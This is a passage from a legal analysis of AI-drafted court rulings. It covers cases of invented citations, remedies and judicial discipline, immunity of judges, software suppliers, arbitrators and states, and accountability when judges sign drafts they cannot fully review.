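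Much of the burden of the remedy falls on the teachers and students, although nobody has accused them of fabricating anything. Unless they win a rehearing, the state can enforce the disputed parts of the law while a new judge starts over, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

### Drafts that came from lawyers

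In Georgia, invented cases reached judges through lawyers. Trial judges there often ask the winning side to draft the order, much as the judge in *Anderson* did.

A jury convicted Hannah Payne of murder in 2023, and she asked for a new trial. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft her briefs opposing the request and a proposed order denying it. The judge signed a version of that order in September 2025. In *Payne v. State*, the Georgia Supreme Court counted nine citations to cases that don't exist or don't support the point they are cited for.

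The problem came to light when the justices heard Payne's appeal, according to the news site SAN. Leslie first told them that she was not aware of any nonexistent cases in her brief and that someone had revised her proposed order. In an affidavit later that month, she admitted using AI. Law & Crime reports that her draft was 37 pages long and the signed order was 33, so somebody had edited it. Such changes reassured the US Supreme Court in *Anderson*, but Payne's case shows that a judge can cut several pages from a draft without checking the citations in the rest.

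Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court barred Leslie from practicing before it for six months and vacated the trial court's order. The Supreme Court told the trial court to write a new order without fictitious citations and without using a draft from either side's lawyers. The conviction stands unless the trial court grants a new trial.

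A month later the Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed a similar order in a race discrimination suit by three former employees of the Henry County school district. The trial judge had refused to throw out their claims in an order that the employees' lawyer had drafted. According to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*, the order relied on at least one invented case and contained other legal errors. The appeals judges found it "troubling" that the lawyer had submitted the draft and "regrettable" that the trial judge had missed the mistakes. They reversed parts of the decision and vacated the ruling on the federal discrimination claims, which the trial judge must reconsider under the correct legal standards.

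Neither court banned lawyers' drafts in general. The Georgia Supreme Court only urged trial judges to review them on the assumption that AI may have helped write them. A judge who asks for a draft because she is short of time may not have time for that review.

### Discipline for judges

Leslie was barred from appearing before Georgia's highest court for six months, while Wingate was removed from one case. Part of the reason for the difference is that appeal courts mainly correct rulings and leave the discipline of judges to other bodies.

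Under a 1980 statute, anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge. The judges who run the circuit can censure her or stop giving her new cases for a time, but only Congress can remove her. The statute also lets those judges dismiss a complaint that directly concerns the merits of a ruling, since the remedy for a bad ruling is an appeal. A complaint that a judge relied on an AI's misreading of a precedent is plainly about the merits. Signing an AI-drafted order without reading it looks more like misconduct, but a complainant would have trouble proving that the judge hadn't read it.

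Neals and Wingate each wrote that they had taken appropriate action over the junior person involved. Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft, and his staff attach printed copies of all cited cases.

State bodies can act against their states' judges. The Georgia Supreme Court wrote that nothing in its decision limits the state's Judicial Qualifications Commission, according to Spill's *Georgia High Court Admonishes DA's Office*. The Oklahoma judge who relied on cases invented by ChatGPT came under investigation, so the judge's conduct was in question as well as the order.

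Much of what the public knows about the two federal cases comes from the Senate. Grassley (2025) listed the errors in Wingate's order and asked him about AI. In their replies, Wingate and Neals explained far more than either had told the parties in a ruling. This worked because the errors had already made the news, and a senator will not write a letter about every small case, such as a dispute over a rental deposit.

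### Awards that courts can barely review

An arbitrator who made the same mistakes would face much less scrutiny. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act allows a court to set aside an award if it was obtained by corruption or fraud, or if the arbitrator showed evident bias, committed serious procedural misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or exceeded their powers. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the parties cannot add to this list by contract.

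Ordinary mistakes of law or fact are not among the grounds for overturning an arbitration award. Suppose an arbitrator lets the landlord keep the $1,100 because of a precedent that ChatGPT invented. An appeals court would probably reverse a trial judge who ruled on that basis, but the arbitrator's award might well stand. Some courts also overturn awards made in "manifest disregard" of the law. That normally means the arbitrator knew the rule and ignored it, whereas an arbitrator fooled by an invented case thought he was following the law.

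In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, filed in a California federal court in April 2025, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve claimed that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. He argued that doing so would exceed the arbitrator's powers, because the parties had agreed to have a person decide.

This argument doesn't depend on the award being wrong, so it avoids the rule that protects mistaken awards. But it requires proof that software made the decision, and the consumer's evidence was indirect. He alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article, that the award contained facts missing from the record, and that a passage looked machine-written according to ChatGPT. Models are unreliable at recognizing machine-written text. The facts missing from the record are better evidence, although people also misremember testimony.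 Courts generally don't let the losing side question an arbitrator about how he reached his decision, just as *Morgan* protects judges from such questioning.

The argument would be weaker against the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, because the parties there consent to the software's preliminary decision. But if the human arbitrator signed the draft without reading it, the losing party could still argue that the arbitrator never used the power the parties gave him.

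### A clean opinion with hidden reasons

Every error that led a court to act in these cases conflicted with a document outside the ruling. Anyone could compare Wingate's list of plaintiffs with the complaint, his quotations with the statute, and *Cousins* with the published reports. No similar document shows whether a court's stated reasons produced its result.

The question at the Fifth Circuit's oral argument was whether false material had influenced the decision, but when an opinion is a rationalization, even its true material may not have influenced the decision. If the clerk's draft had named the right parties and cited only real cases, the state's lawyers would have had no errors of this kind to report, and Grassley would have had no reason to write. The panel could still have corrected Wingate's reading of the law, which it reviews afresh, but probably nobody outside his chambers would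 know that Perplexity had been used.

A federal trial judge told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI in a Texas election case. In February 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel reviewing one of his Texas election rulings said it was unsure whether he had meant that case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). The panel could only give a general warning that judges must not hand their judgment over to AI.

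The new checks in Wingate's chambers could make such use of AI harder to detect. Printing every cited case should remove the invented ones, which is an improvement, but invented cases first made people suspect AI. Neither judge's letter describes the prompts, so it is unclear whether anyone told the software which side should win.

The panel's point about the deleted facts comes closest to a test for hidden reasons. Wingate accidentally ran a crude faithfulness test when he removed four declarations and three canceled programs but kept the same result. This doesn't prove that the deleted facts played no part, because the remaining evidence may have been enough to support the result. But it gives a court grounds to ask why the result didn't change. The panel could compare the two orders only because the state had attached the original to a motion, which Smith called lucky.

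Appeal courts could ask that question whenever a judge corrects an AI-drafted ruling. The Georgia Supreme Court's remedy goes further in one way, because it requires the trial court to write its own reasons for keeping Payne in prison or giving her a new trial. If the judge can't justify the first order in writing, the judge may discover that it was wrong. But the instruction bars only drafts from the lawyers, so the judge could still ask a language model to write the new order.

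## Who can be sued for a wrong AI ruling

A new order can correct a ruling, but it doesn't compensate anyone for the harm the old one did. Suppose the tenant loses her $1,100 because a language model confused her photographs with pictures of another apartment, and the judge signed its draft without opening the file. She has to borrow the deposit for her next home at high interest. A successful appeal gets her the $1,100 a year later, but nobody repays the interest or the wages she lost by going to court. To recover those losses, she might sue the judge, the software supplier or the state, or the arbitrator if the dispute had gone to arbitration.

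### The judge

American judges have absolute immunity, so nobody can sue them for damages over a judicial act unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. The main precedent is *Bradley v. Fisher* (1872). Joseph Bradley had defended a man accused of helping plot Abraham Lincoln's murder. The trial judge, George Fisher, accused Bradley of threatening him and barred him from practicing in that court. Bradley sued and lost. The Supreme Court thought judges must be free to act on their convictions without fearing personal consequences, and it protected even judges accused of malice or corruption.

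One exception to this immunity is when a judge acts in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". The justices gave the example of a probate judge, whose court handles only wills and estates, trying someone for a crime. A criminal judge who convicts someone of a crime that doesn't exist has only exceeded his jurisdiction, so he remains immune.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) shows how narrow this exception is. In 1971 a mother asked an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, to let a doctor sterilize her 15-year-old daughter, Linda. The mother described Linda as mentally disabled, although Linda had moved up with her class every year in public school. Stump approved the request the same day without a hearing and without telling Linda, who went into the hospital believing that surgeons would remove her appendix. She learned that she had been sterilized about two years later, when she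 was married and could not become pregnant. The justices held that Stump was immune, even if he was wrong to grant the request, because his court had broad jurisdiction and no Indiana law prevented him from considering it.

The other exception covers acts that are not judicial. Linda's lawyers argued that Stump's approval was not a judicial act because the request had no docket number and Linda had no notice, hearing or guardian to speak for her. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument. It asked whether judges normally perform that kind of function and whether the people involved had dealt with Stump as a judge. The tenant would fail on both points, since judges ordinarily decide who gets a deposit and she went to court to have a judge do it.

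Someone harmed by a wrong AI ruling might do better by suing over how the court adopted the software than over the ruling itself. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), an Illinois judge had demoted and fired a probation officer, Cynthia Forrester, who sued him for sex discrimination. A jury awarded her nearly $82,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Says Judge May Be Sued for Personnel Acts*. The U.S. Supreme Court held that firing an employee is not a judicial act, so the judge did not have absolute immunity.

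By the same reasoning, a chief judge who buys a drafting tool and tells colleagues to use it is probably doing administrative work. But officials who lack absolute immunity usually have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violate a clearly established right. There is no clearly established right to have a court test its software before using it. The tenant would also have to show more than negligence, because negligence alone does not violate the constitutional right to due process.

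A judge who is immune from damages can still be disciplined or criminally charged. Bloomberg Law's *Court Advised to Reject Indicted Judge Dugan's Immunity Defense* (2025) reports that a federal magistrate judge refused to extend civil immunity to the prosecution of a Milwaukee judge accused of helping a migrant avoid arrest.

### A ruling with no human thought

T. Matthew Phillips tried to use both exceptions when he sued Mari Parlade, a Nevada family court judge, claiming that she had relied wholly on AI to decide his motions. He argued that a ruling made without human thought is not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegates the entire decision acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction.

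Phillips had little evidence. Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that Parlade had denied five of Phillips's motions as frivolous because they lacked a required heading, "Memorandum of Points and Authorities". Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters, and that a person who read the motions would have seen it. But a hurried clerk could also have missed it, and a language model would probably have recognized the words even without capitals.

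On August 12, 2026, federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade* and barred Phillips from filing the claim again. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) quotes her reasoning. To decide whether Parlade's act was judicial, Navarro considered four factors:

- whether the act is a normal judicial function
- whether the events occurred in the judge's chambers
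- whether the dispute centered on a case before the judge
- whether it arose from dealing with the judge in her official capacity

Issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function, and the dispute was about Phillips's own case. He had not alleged that anything happened outside Parlade's chambers. A later plaintiff could point out that the model ran in a distant data center, but that would hardly help, since judges also work from home. Phillips had no precedent for his jurisdiction argument.

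Navarro ruled that the suit would fail even if everything Phillips alleged were true, so she did not decide whether Parlade had used AI. Berman, in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, adds that nothing in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI.

Phillips was also a poor plaintiff to test a new legal question. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), this was at least his tenth federal suit over state court proceedings, and he had won none of them. Phillips, a lawyer licensed in California, represented himself. In *Plaintiff's Response to Order to Show Cause* (2025), he accepted limits on his future lawsuits but asked the court to call him "hyper-litigious" instead of "vexatious". He also insisted that the AI claim raised questions no court had decided.

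Neither Berman nor Yona mentions an appeal. Any appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, which would consider the immunity question from scratch but has applied the same law to other judges. For example, the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld a dismissal for judicial immunity, citing a precedent that lists the factors Navarro used. Navarro's ruling does not bind other judges, so another court could decide the question differently.

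Phillips's argument conflicts with how the Supreme Court identifies a judicial act, though it has some appeal because a judge who lets software decide has not exercised the judgment that immunity protects. In *Mireles v. Waco* (1991), a lawyer claimed that a judge had ordered police to drag him into the courtroom with excessive force. The justices held that the judge was immune because ordering officers to bring a lawyer to court is a normal judicial function, even though ordering violence is not. Had they looked only at the particular act, any bad enough mistake would have counted as nonjudicial. On this approach, Judge Baker's coin toss in the deposit case would also be a judicial act, even though it showed that she was unfit for the job.

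Phillips's argument also has a practical problem. Judicial immunity protects judges from being sued as well as from paying damages, so courts try to apply it before anyone gathers evidence. If someone could defeat immunity by claiming that the judge hadn't thought about the case, any losing party could make that claim. The judge would then have to defend herself by testifying about how she reached her decision, which *United States v. Morgan* was meant to prevent.

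The argument would be stronger if a court let a system issue rulings without assigning a judge, because no judge would have performed a judicial act, even badly. The tenant could argue that the ruling is void and sue the officials who turned the system on. They would probably reply that they were carrying out a judicial function, but deciding to turn on the system looks more like running an office than deciding her case.

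### The company that supplied the software

Judges' immunity also covers court staff whose work is an integral part of the judicial function, a rule the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia repeated in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* in *Sieber v. District of Columbia*. Courts generally apply this rule to law clerks who draft opinions. A software company could argue that its program does the same work.

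The main obstacle is *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993). Jeffrey Antoine had appealed his conviction for bank robbery, but the court reporter lost many of her notes and never produced a complete transcript. The appeal took years, and he eventually had to be tried again. He sued the reporter and the firm that employed her. The Supreme Court unanimously denied them absolute immunity. It explained that people who help judges share the judges' immunity when they exercise similar judgment, whereas a court reporter's job is to record what people say word for word.

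A program that only transcribes hearings or summarizes files resembles a court reporter, so its supplier should have no immunity. Recommending who should win is much closer to judging, so the supplier of a program that does this would have a better claim to immunity, even though the product is riskier. A court could avoid this odd result by asking whose judgment the immunity is meant to protect. The supplier's engineers never considered whether the tenant's paint was worn or damaged, and fear cannot stop the program from ruling for her.

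The supplier might instead compare itself to a witness, since a model also supplies information that a judge may believe or reject. Absolute immunity covers even witnesses accused of lying in court (Nahmod Law, 2025). But witnesses testify under oath, and the other side can usually question them. The tenant had no chance to question the program and may not have known that the judge was using it.

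The judge's immunity also doesn't automatically protect a private company. After Linda Sparkman sued, the trial court dismissed her constitutional claims against the doctors and the hospital as well, reasoning that Stump was the only state official involved and he was immune. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Dennis v. Sparks* (1980), holding that private parties who had allegedly bribed a Texas judge could be sued even though the judge was immune. A company that secretly conspired with a judge to favor landlords could also be sued.

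Even without immunity, the supplier may not be liable. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, but a court must first accept that the software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool. A New Jersey court had released a man after using the tool, and days later he allegedly murdered her son. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the tool was not a product under New Jersey law because the foundation behind it had not distributed it commercially and because information and recommendations are not like tangible goods.

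The first reason would not help a company that sells its software to courts, though the second might. *Rodgers* is also nonprecedential, so later courts do not have to follow it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The tenant could try to use that distinction by complaining that the software mixed up files from different cases, which is a design fault, rather than that it misunderstood the law on wear.

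Courts have so far decided little about such suits. *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a lawyer who filed a brief with AI-generated errors, then sued OpenAI and the court officials who had referred her for discipline. The judge held that the officials were immune and declined to hear the state-law product claims against OpenAI, without deciding whether those claims had merit.

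Another problem for the tenant is that she lost only money. American product liability law mostly covers injuries and damage to property, and leaves purely financial losses to contracts. The supplier's contract is with the court, not with her.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, but that doesn't help the tenant. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A person harmed by a defective product need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The supplier cannot reduce what it owes by blaming a third party who also contributed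 to the harm, so it could not use the judge's signature as a defense.

But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Its recitals exclude financial loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy when they are the only harm. The tenant therefore could not recover her interest payments. Daniel Reyes, the defendant the bail software recommended detaining, could not recover for lost liberty alone, but he might have a claim if detention caused a psychiatric illness. He would still have to connect the illness to a defect in the software, and a wrong prediction about one person is not necessarily a defect.

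In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people with other kinds of loss. It would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. It could have helped with existing claims under national law, including discrimination claims, but would not have created new grounds for suing. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because the member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it.

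### The arbitrator

If the tenant's lease had sent the dispute to arbitration, she would face immunity there too. American courts give arbitrators much the same protection as they give judges, and usually extend it to the institutions that administer arbitrations. Contracts add to this protection, as when parties using the American Arbitration Association's ordinary commercial rules agree that neither the association nor the arbitrator will be liable for any act or omission in the case.

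Arbitrators have sometimes lost this protection for failing to decide. In *Baar v. Tigerman* (1983), a California appeal court allowed a suit against an arbitrator who had missed the deadline for his award after four years of hearings. The judges thought immunity should protect a decision, not a failure to make one. A losing party could argue that an arbitrator who signs a machine's award unread has also failed to decide. This argument is better than Phillips's, because an arbitrator has a contract with the parties and they may have chosen her for her personal judgment. But she has at least issued an award, which the arbitrator in *Baar* had not.

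The association has an unusual role in cases that use its AI arbitrator, because it both administers the case and provides the software that proposes the result. American courts protect institutions when they do work closely tied to the arbitration, and drafting an award is very closely tied to it. English law is less clear. The Arbitration Act 1996 protects arbitrators unless they act in bad faith. It gives institutions similar protection when they appoint an arbitrator, and protects them from liability for that arbitrator's mistakes, but it doesn't mention an institution's own software. A contract could protect the institution instead, although consumer law may limit how far a business can exclude its liability to a tenant.

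### The state

The tenant cannot avoid a judge's immunity by suing the state that employs the judge. American states are generally immune from damages suits in federal court unless they consent or Congress has validly allowed the suit. A suit against a judge in her official capacity counts as a suit against the state. The tenant also cannot rely on the rule that employers pay for their employees' wrongs, because the Ninth Circuit has noted that it doesn't apply when the employee is immune.

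EU countries can owe damages for their courts' mistakes about EU law. In *Köbler* (2003), a professor sued Austria after its highest administrative court refused to count his years at universities in other EU countries toward a pay supplement. The EU's Court of Justice held that a state can be liable when a court of last instance, whose decisions nobody can appeal, breaches EU law. The broken rule must give rights to individuals, the breach must be manifest, and it must have directly caused the loss. The Austrian court had broken EU law, but not manifestly, so Köbler received no damages.

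Most deposit disputes involve only national law, so *Köbler* would not apply. But EU law on unfair contract terms covers leases between professional landlords and consumers. If the ruling enforced a clause that made every tenant pay for repainting, and no appeal was possible, the tenant might have a claim. She would not have to prove that a machine wrote the ruling. An invented precedent could help show that the mistake was manifest, but only if the ruling also got EU law wrong.

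The Court of Justice went further in *Traghetti del Mediterraneo* (2006). A bankrupt Italian ferry company claimed that Italy's highest court had misapplied EU rules on competition and state subsidies. A 1988 Italian statute excluded liability for how judges interpret the law or assess facts and evidence. The Court of Justice held that Italy could not use this exclusion to escape liability for manifest breaches of EU law by its highest courts, since those breaches often occur when judges interpret the law.

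Italy amended the statute in 2015, and the new version also covers mistakes about national law. Someone harmed by a judge's intentional wrong or gross fault can usually sue the state after using the ordinary appeals. Gross fault includes distorting the evidence and asserting a fact that the case file indisputably rules out. If the cause was inexcusable negligence, the state must then recover some of the money from the judge, up to half a year's net salary. This limit does not apply if the wrong was intentional.

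This fits the tenant's case well, because a ruling based on photographs of a different apartment arguably distorts the evidence, whether a person or an AI mixed up the files. Since 2025, an Italian law on AI has also reserved all decisions about the law, the facts and the evidence for the judge. A judge in Italy who signs a draft without reading it would therefore struggle to claim that her negligence was excusable.

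People imprisoned for crimes they didn't commit may have another source of compensation. A US federal statute provides up to $50,000 for each year of wrongful imprisonment, or $100,000 for each year on death row, and most states have their own schemes. Protocol 7 to the European Convention on Human Rights requires compensation when a new fact shows conclusively that there was a miscarriage of justice, unless the convicted person was responsible for hiding that fact. These schemes do not require proof of who was at fault, which is a great advantage if a model, a clerk and a judge all contributed to the mistake. But they typically require evidence of innocence, so Hannah Payne could not claim merely because the order denying her a new trial cited invented cases.

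### Whether the reasons for immunity apply to a machine

Judges are immune mainly so that they can decide independently. A judge who feared a lawsuit from every rich litigant might start to rule for rich litigants. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, identifies a newer danger, that judges who fear liability may follow the AI's recommendation against their own judgment. A judge can blame the software for a wrong ruling if she followed it, but not if she overruled it. This is a good reason to keep judges immune even when they use AI, although immunity also gives them less reason to check its drafts.

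Software has no such fears, but its supplier can be afraid of lawsuits and can change the software. Suppose that landlords who wrongly lose sue the supplier one time in ten, while tenants who wrongly lose sue one time in a hundred, and each successful claim costs the same. Let p be the probability that the tenant should win. The supplier's expected cost is proportional to 0.1(1 − p) if the software rules for the tenant and to 0.01p if it rules for the landlord. A supplier that wanted only to minimize its costs would have the software rule for the tenant only when

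0.1(1 − p) < 0.01p, or p > 10/11 ≈ 0.91

These numbers are invented, but they show why unlimited liability for suppliers could be bad for tenants. A supplier's immunity could therefore be limited to claims that its software should have ruled the other way, leaving it liable for faults unrelated to the merits, such as mixing up files or falsifying test results. That liability would give it a reason to test the software without giving it a reason to favor landlords.

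Immunity also protects finality, because a losing party who could sue the judge would in effect get to retry the case. This reason applies nearly as well to a supplier. To prove her loss, the tenant has to show that she should have won, so a second court would have to decide whether the paint was worn. In *Köbler*, the Court of Justice answered a similar objection by saying that an award of damages against the state leaves the original judgment in force. Another possible solution is for courts to make the tenant win her appeal before she sues the supplier. American law has a similar rule under *Heck v. Humphrey* (1994), where a convicted person generally cannot get damages for an unconstitutional conviction until it has been overturned.

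The third reason for immunity is that people can appeal instead of suing. Linda Sparkman could not appeal because she did not know about the order. In his dissent in *Stump*, Justice Lewis Powell argued that a judge should not be immune for an act that leaves people no other way to protect their rights. Errors in AI-drafted rulings can raise a similar problem. If the tenant first learns a year after the ruling that the software used the wrong photographs, the deadline for an appeal will probably have passed.

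People who were not parties to a case usually cannot appeal. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit says landowner cannot sue ex-Routt County judge for statements* (2026) describes a woman whose sister had been convicted of blocking a road with a gate. The judge who upheld the conviction wrote that the road benefited several properties, including the woman's. She thought neighbors could use his words to claim access to her driveway, so she sued him, without success. Judge Wingate's order wrongly named outsiders as plaintiffs. If a model invents something more damaging about an outsider and a judge signs it, that person may be unable to appeal or to sue anyone.

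## Who answers for the decision when no one can be sued

People who can't sue may still be owed an explanation. The landlord who lost the $1,100 might want to hear why from someone who has to tell him and will face consequences if the explanation is bad. Lawyers and political scientists call this answerability.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a judge, and a forum, such as an appeal court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify her conduct to the forum, which can question her and pass judgment, and she may face consequences. These need not be punishments, and the forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen, for example, can expose mismanagement but usually leave it to parliament to act. But if no consequences are possible, Bovens thinks the actor is only supplying information.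 Openness alone isn't enough either, because a court could publish all its prompts without anyone in particular examining them.

### What an immune judge still faces

A judge who is immune from damages still answers to several forums. An appeal court can reverse her decision, and Bovens counts the power to block or change a decision as a consequence. But appeal judges don't normally ask her questions, so she has to explain her decision in her opinion.

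Disciplinary bodies can question a judge, and appeal courts can criticize her by name. Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge in March for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had submitted. Yvonne Campos, a San Diego judge, told a conference at Stanford that the decision was a warning that judges can face discipline for signing unchecked AI work. Following official advice may help a judge who gets into trouble, because disciplinary authorities may take into account her compliance with guidance from the Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board (*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

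Judges can also lose their jobs. The US Senate has removed eight federal judges after impeachment. In 2018 California voters recalled Aaron Persky, a judge who had sentenced a Stanford student to six months in jail for sexual assault. The state's judicial commission had already cleared Persky of misconduct. His case shows a danger of answerability, since the people a judge answers to can punish the judge for a lawful but unpopular ruling.

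Public criticism worked unusually well on Judges Neals and Wingate, who explained their faulty orders and changed their procedures after Senator Grassley wrote to them. He also called on both judges to restore the original orders to the docket, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Grassley could not reverse a ruling or discipline anyone himself, but the publicity was a consequence in Bovens's sense.

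None of this works on a language model, which will write an explanation for anyone who asks but has no career or reputation to lose if the explanation is false. Quebec's courts say in joint guidelines that generative AI "is not subject to any form of accountability", as Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* reports.

### Whether anyone is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and control it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do after it has learned. So the machine may cause harm for which nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

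Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that deliberately kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not foresee that choice, and may have warned the army that the weapon could choose badly. The officer who sent it into battle did not choose its target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

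In the deposit case, the supplier never saw the photographs, the court administrator never saw the file, and the judge may have seen only the draft. Each can truthfully say they did not decide that the scuffs were ordinary wear.

One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict how it will turn out. A court that installs software knowing it makes unpredictable mistakes has chosen to expose litigants to them. Sparrow thought that holding an officer responsible on this basis became less fair as weapons became more autonomous, because the officer's orders would explain less of what the weapon did. But a court has more control than the officer, since a proposed ruling has no effect until someone issues it, and the court can require a judge to work through the case first.

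Deborah Johnson, who writes on the ethics of technology, argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to assign responsibility as they develop and adopt a technology. Others would assign responsibility to whoever profits from the system, much as the law makes employers pay for harm their employees do at work. That is a sensible way to handle compensation, and it gives suppliers a reason to be careful.

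These replies mostly identify who should take the blame or pay, and less often who can explain the ruling. A supplier might accept full responsibility, apologize and refund the court, yet still be unable to answer the landlord's question because it has no idea why its model classified the scuffs as wear.

### The rule that the signing judge is responsible

Courts have mostly dealt with this problem by declaring the judge whose name is on the ruling responsible for all of it. Jurisdictions differ on what she must do to meet that responsibility.

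Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for material produced in their name. They must check any information an AI tool provides before relying on it, and always read the underlying documents. UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) describes them as "personally responsible and liable", but the guidance doesn't mention liability, and English judges have wide immunity.

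The judiciary added a position statement in October 2026. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes its requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Under the statement, AI must not determine the outcome or displace the judge's reasoning. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, had used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He took full personal responsibility for the text, explaining that he already knew the answer and could recognize an acceptable one. The review requirement makes most sense when the judge has that knowledge.

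English judges generally don't have to disclose how they prepared a judgment. People who don't know that a judge used AI can't ask whether she checked its work, so she can be fully responsible for the judgment without ever having to answer for her use of AI.

China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in December 2022 that allows AI to assist judges but never to decide for them, however far the technology advances. Judges may use the AI's results only for reference, and responsibility for the ruling stays with whoever makes it. Judges may choose whether to use the tool and can stop at any time. That choice is a valuable protection, because a judge who has to use a system has less control over the rulings she signs.

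Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, issued Resolution 615 in 2025. The resolution requires judges to guide, interpret, verify and revise what generative AI produces, and leaves them fully responsible for their decisions and the information in them. A judge may choose whether to mention in the ruling that AI helped to write it, but the court's internal system must record the use for monitoring and possible audits. An auditor can therefore ask about the use of AI even when the ruling did not disclose it to the landlord.

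American federal judges have only interim guidance from July 2025, which the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described in a letter to Grassley as "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidance cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that they independently verify everything AI produces, and suggests they consider whether to disclose its use. Unusually, it reminds those who approve the use of AI, as well as those who use it, that they are accountable.

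The courts never published the guidance, so the public knows it mainly through that letter. It's hard to hold judges to a rule that people outside the courts can't read. In September 2026 the judge who leads the courts' AI task force said that more guidance might follow within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report.

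Some courts don't consider a judge's review enough. The High Court of Gujarat, in India, bars AI from writing judgments even if a judge reviews them afterward, according to Business Standard's *Gujarat HC bars use of AI for decision-making, drafting of judgment*. Quebec's guidelines forbid using AI to formulate the reasons for a decision, which would rule out a practice of Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas. In areas of law he knows especially well, he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case, according to Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*.

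India's Supreme Court has also dealt with a trial court order that cited fake judgments. Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts* reports the Court's warning that basing a decision on such judgments is misconduct, not merely a mistake in deciding. The warning attaches a consequence to the rule on responsibility, whereas most of the guidance is vague about consequences.

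### Two hundred drafts a day

Suppose a court gives one judge 200 AI-drafted rulings to review each day. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 2.4 minutes for each ruling. At 250 words a minute, she can read 600 words in that time. If the drafts average 1,000 words, she can't finish reading them, let alone open the photographs or the lease.

If a proper check of a deposit case takes 20 minutes, the judge could check 24 in an eight-hour day, and the court would need more than eight judges to check all 200 of the day's drafts. If 5% of the drafts are wrong and she catches three of the ten errors in her hurried reading, she signs seven wrong rulings a day, or about 1,400 in a year of 200 working days. The official rule makes her fully responsible for all of them.

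The workload is hypothetical, but some judges already have very little time per case. Panelists at the Stanford conference described judges handling more than 100 cases on some mornings, which also comes to about 2.4 minutes each if the morning lasts four hours. Many of those cases probably need only a new date or a short order. By contrast, the average Brazilian judge issues 8.6 final rulings a day, which would leave nearly an hour for each if she did nothing else.

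The judge is in what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The human, however, protects the technology, by taking the blame for something they may have had little control over. One of the paper's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room made it seem closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators still received much of the blame.

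The judge with 200 drafts is in a similar position. If reporters discover a bad ruling, they will find her signature on it, but not the name of the administrator who set her workload or the salesperson who promised that one judge could supervise the system. In the simulated judgments of Akdemir and colleagues, she would keep both control and responsibility, but in a crumple zone she is responsible for rulings she doesn't control.

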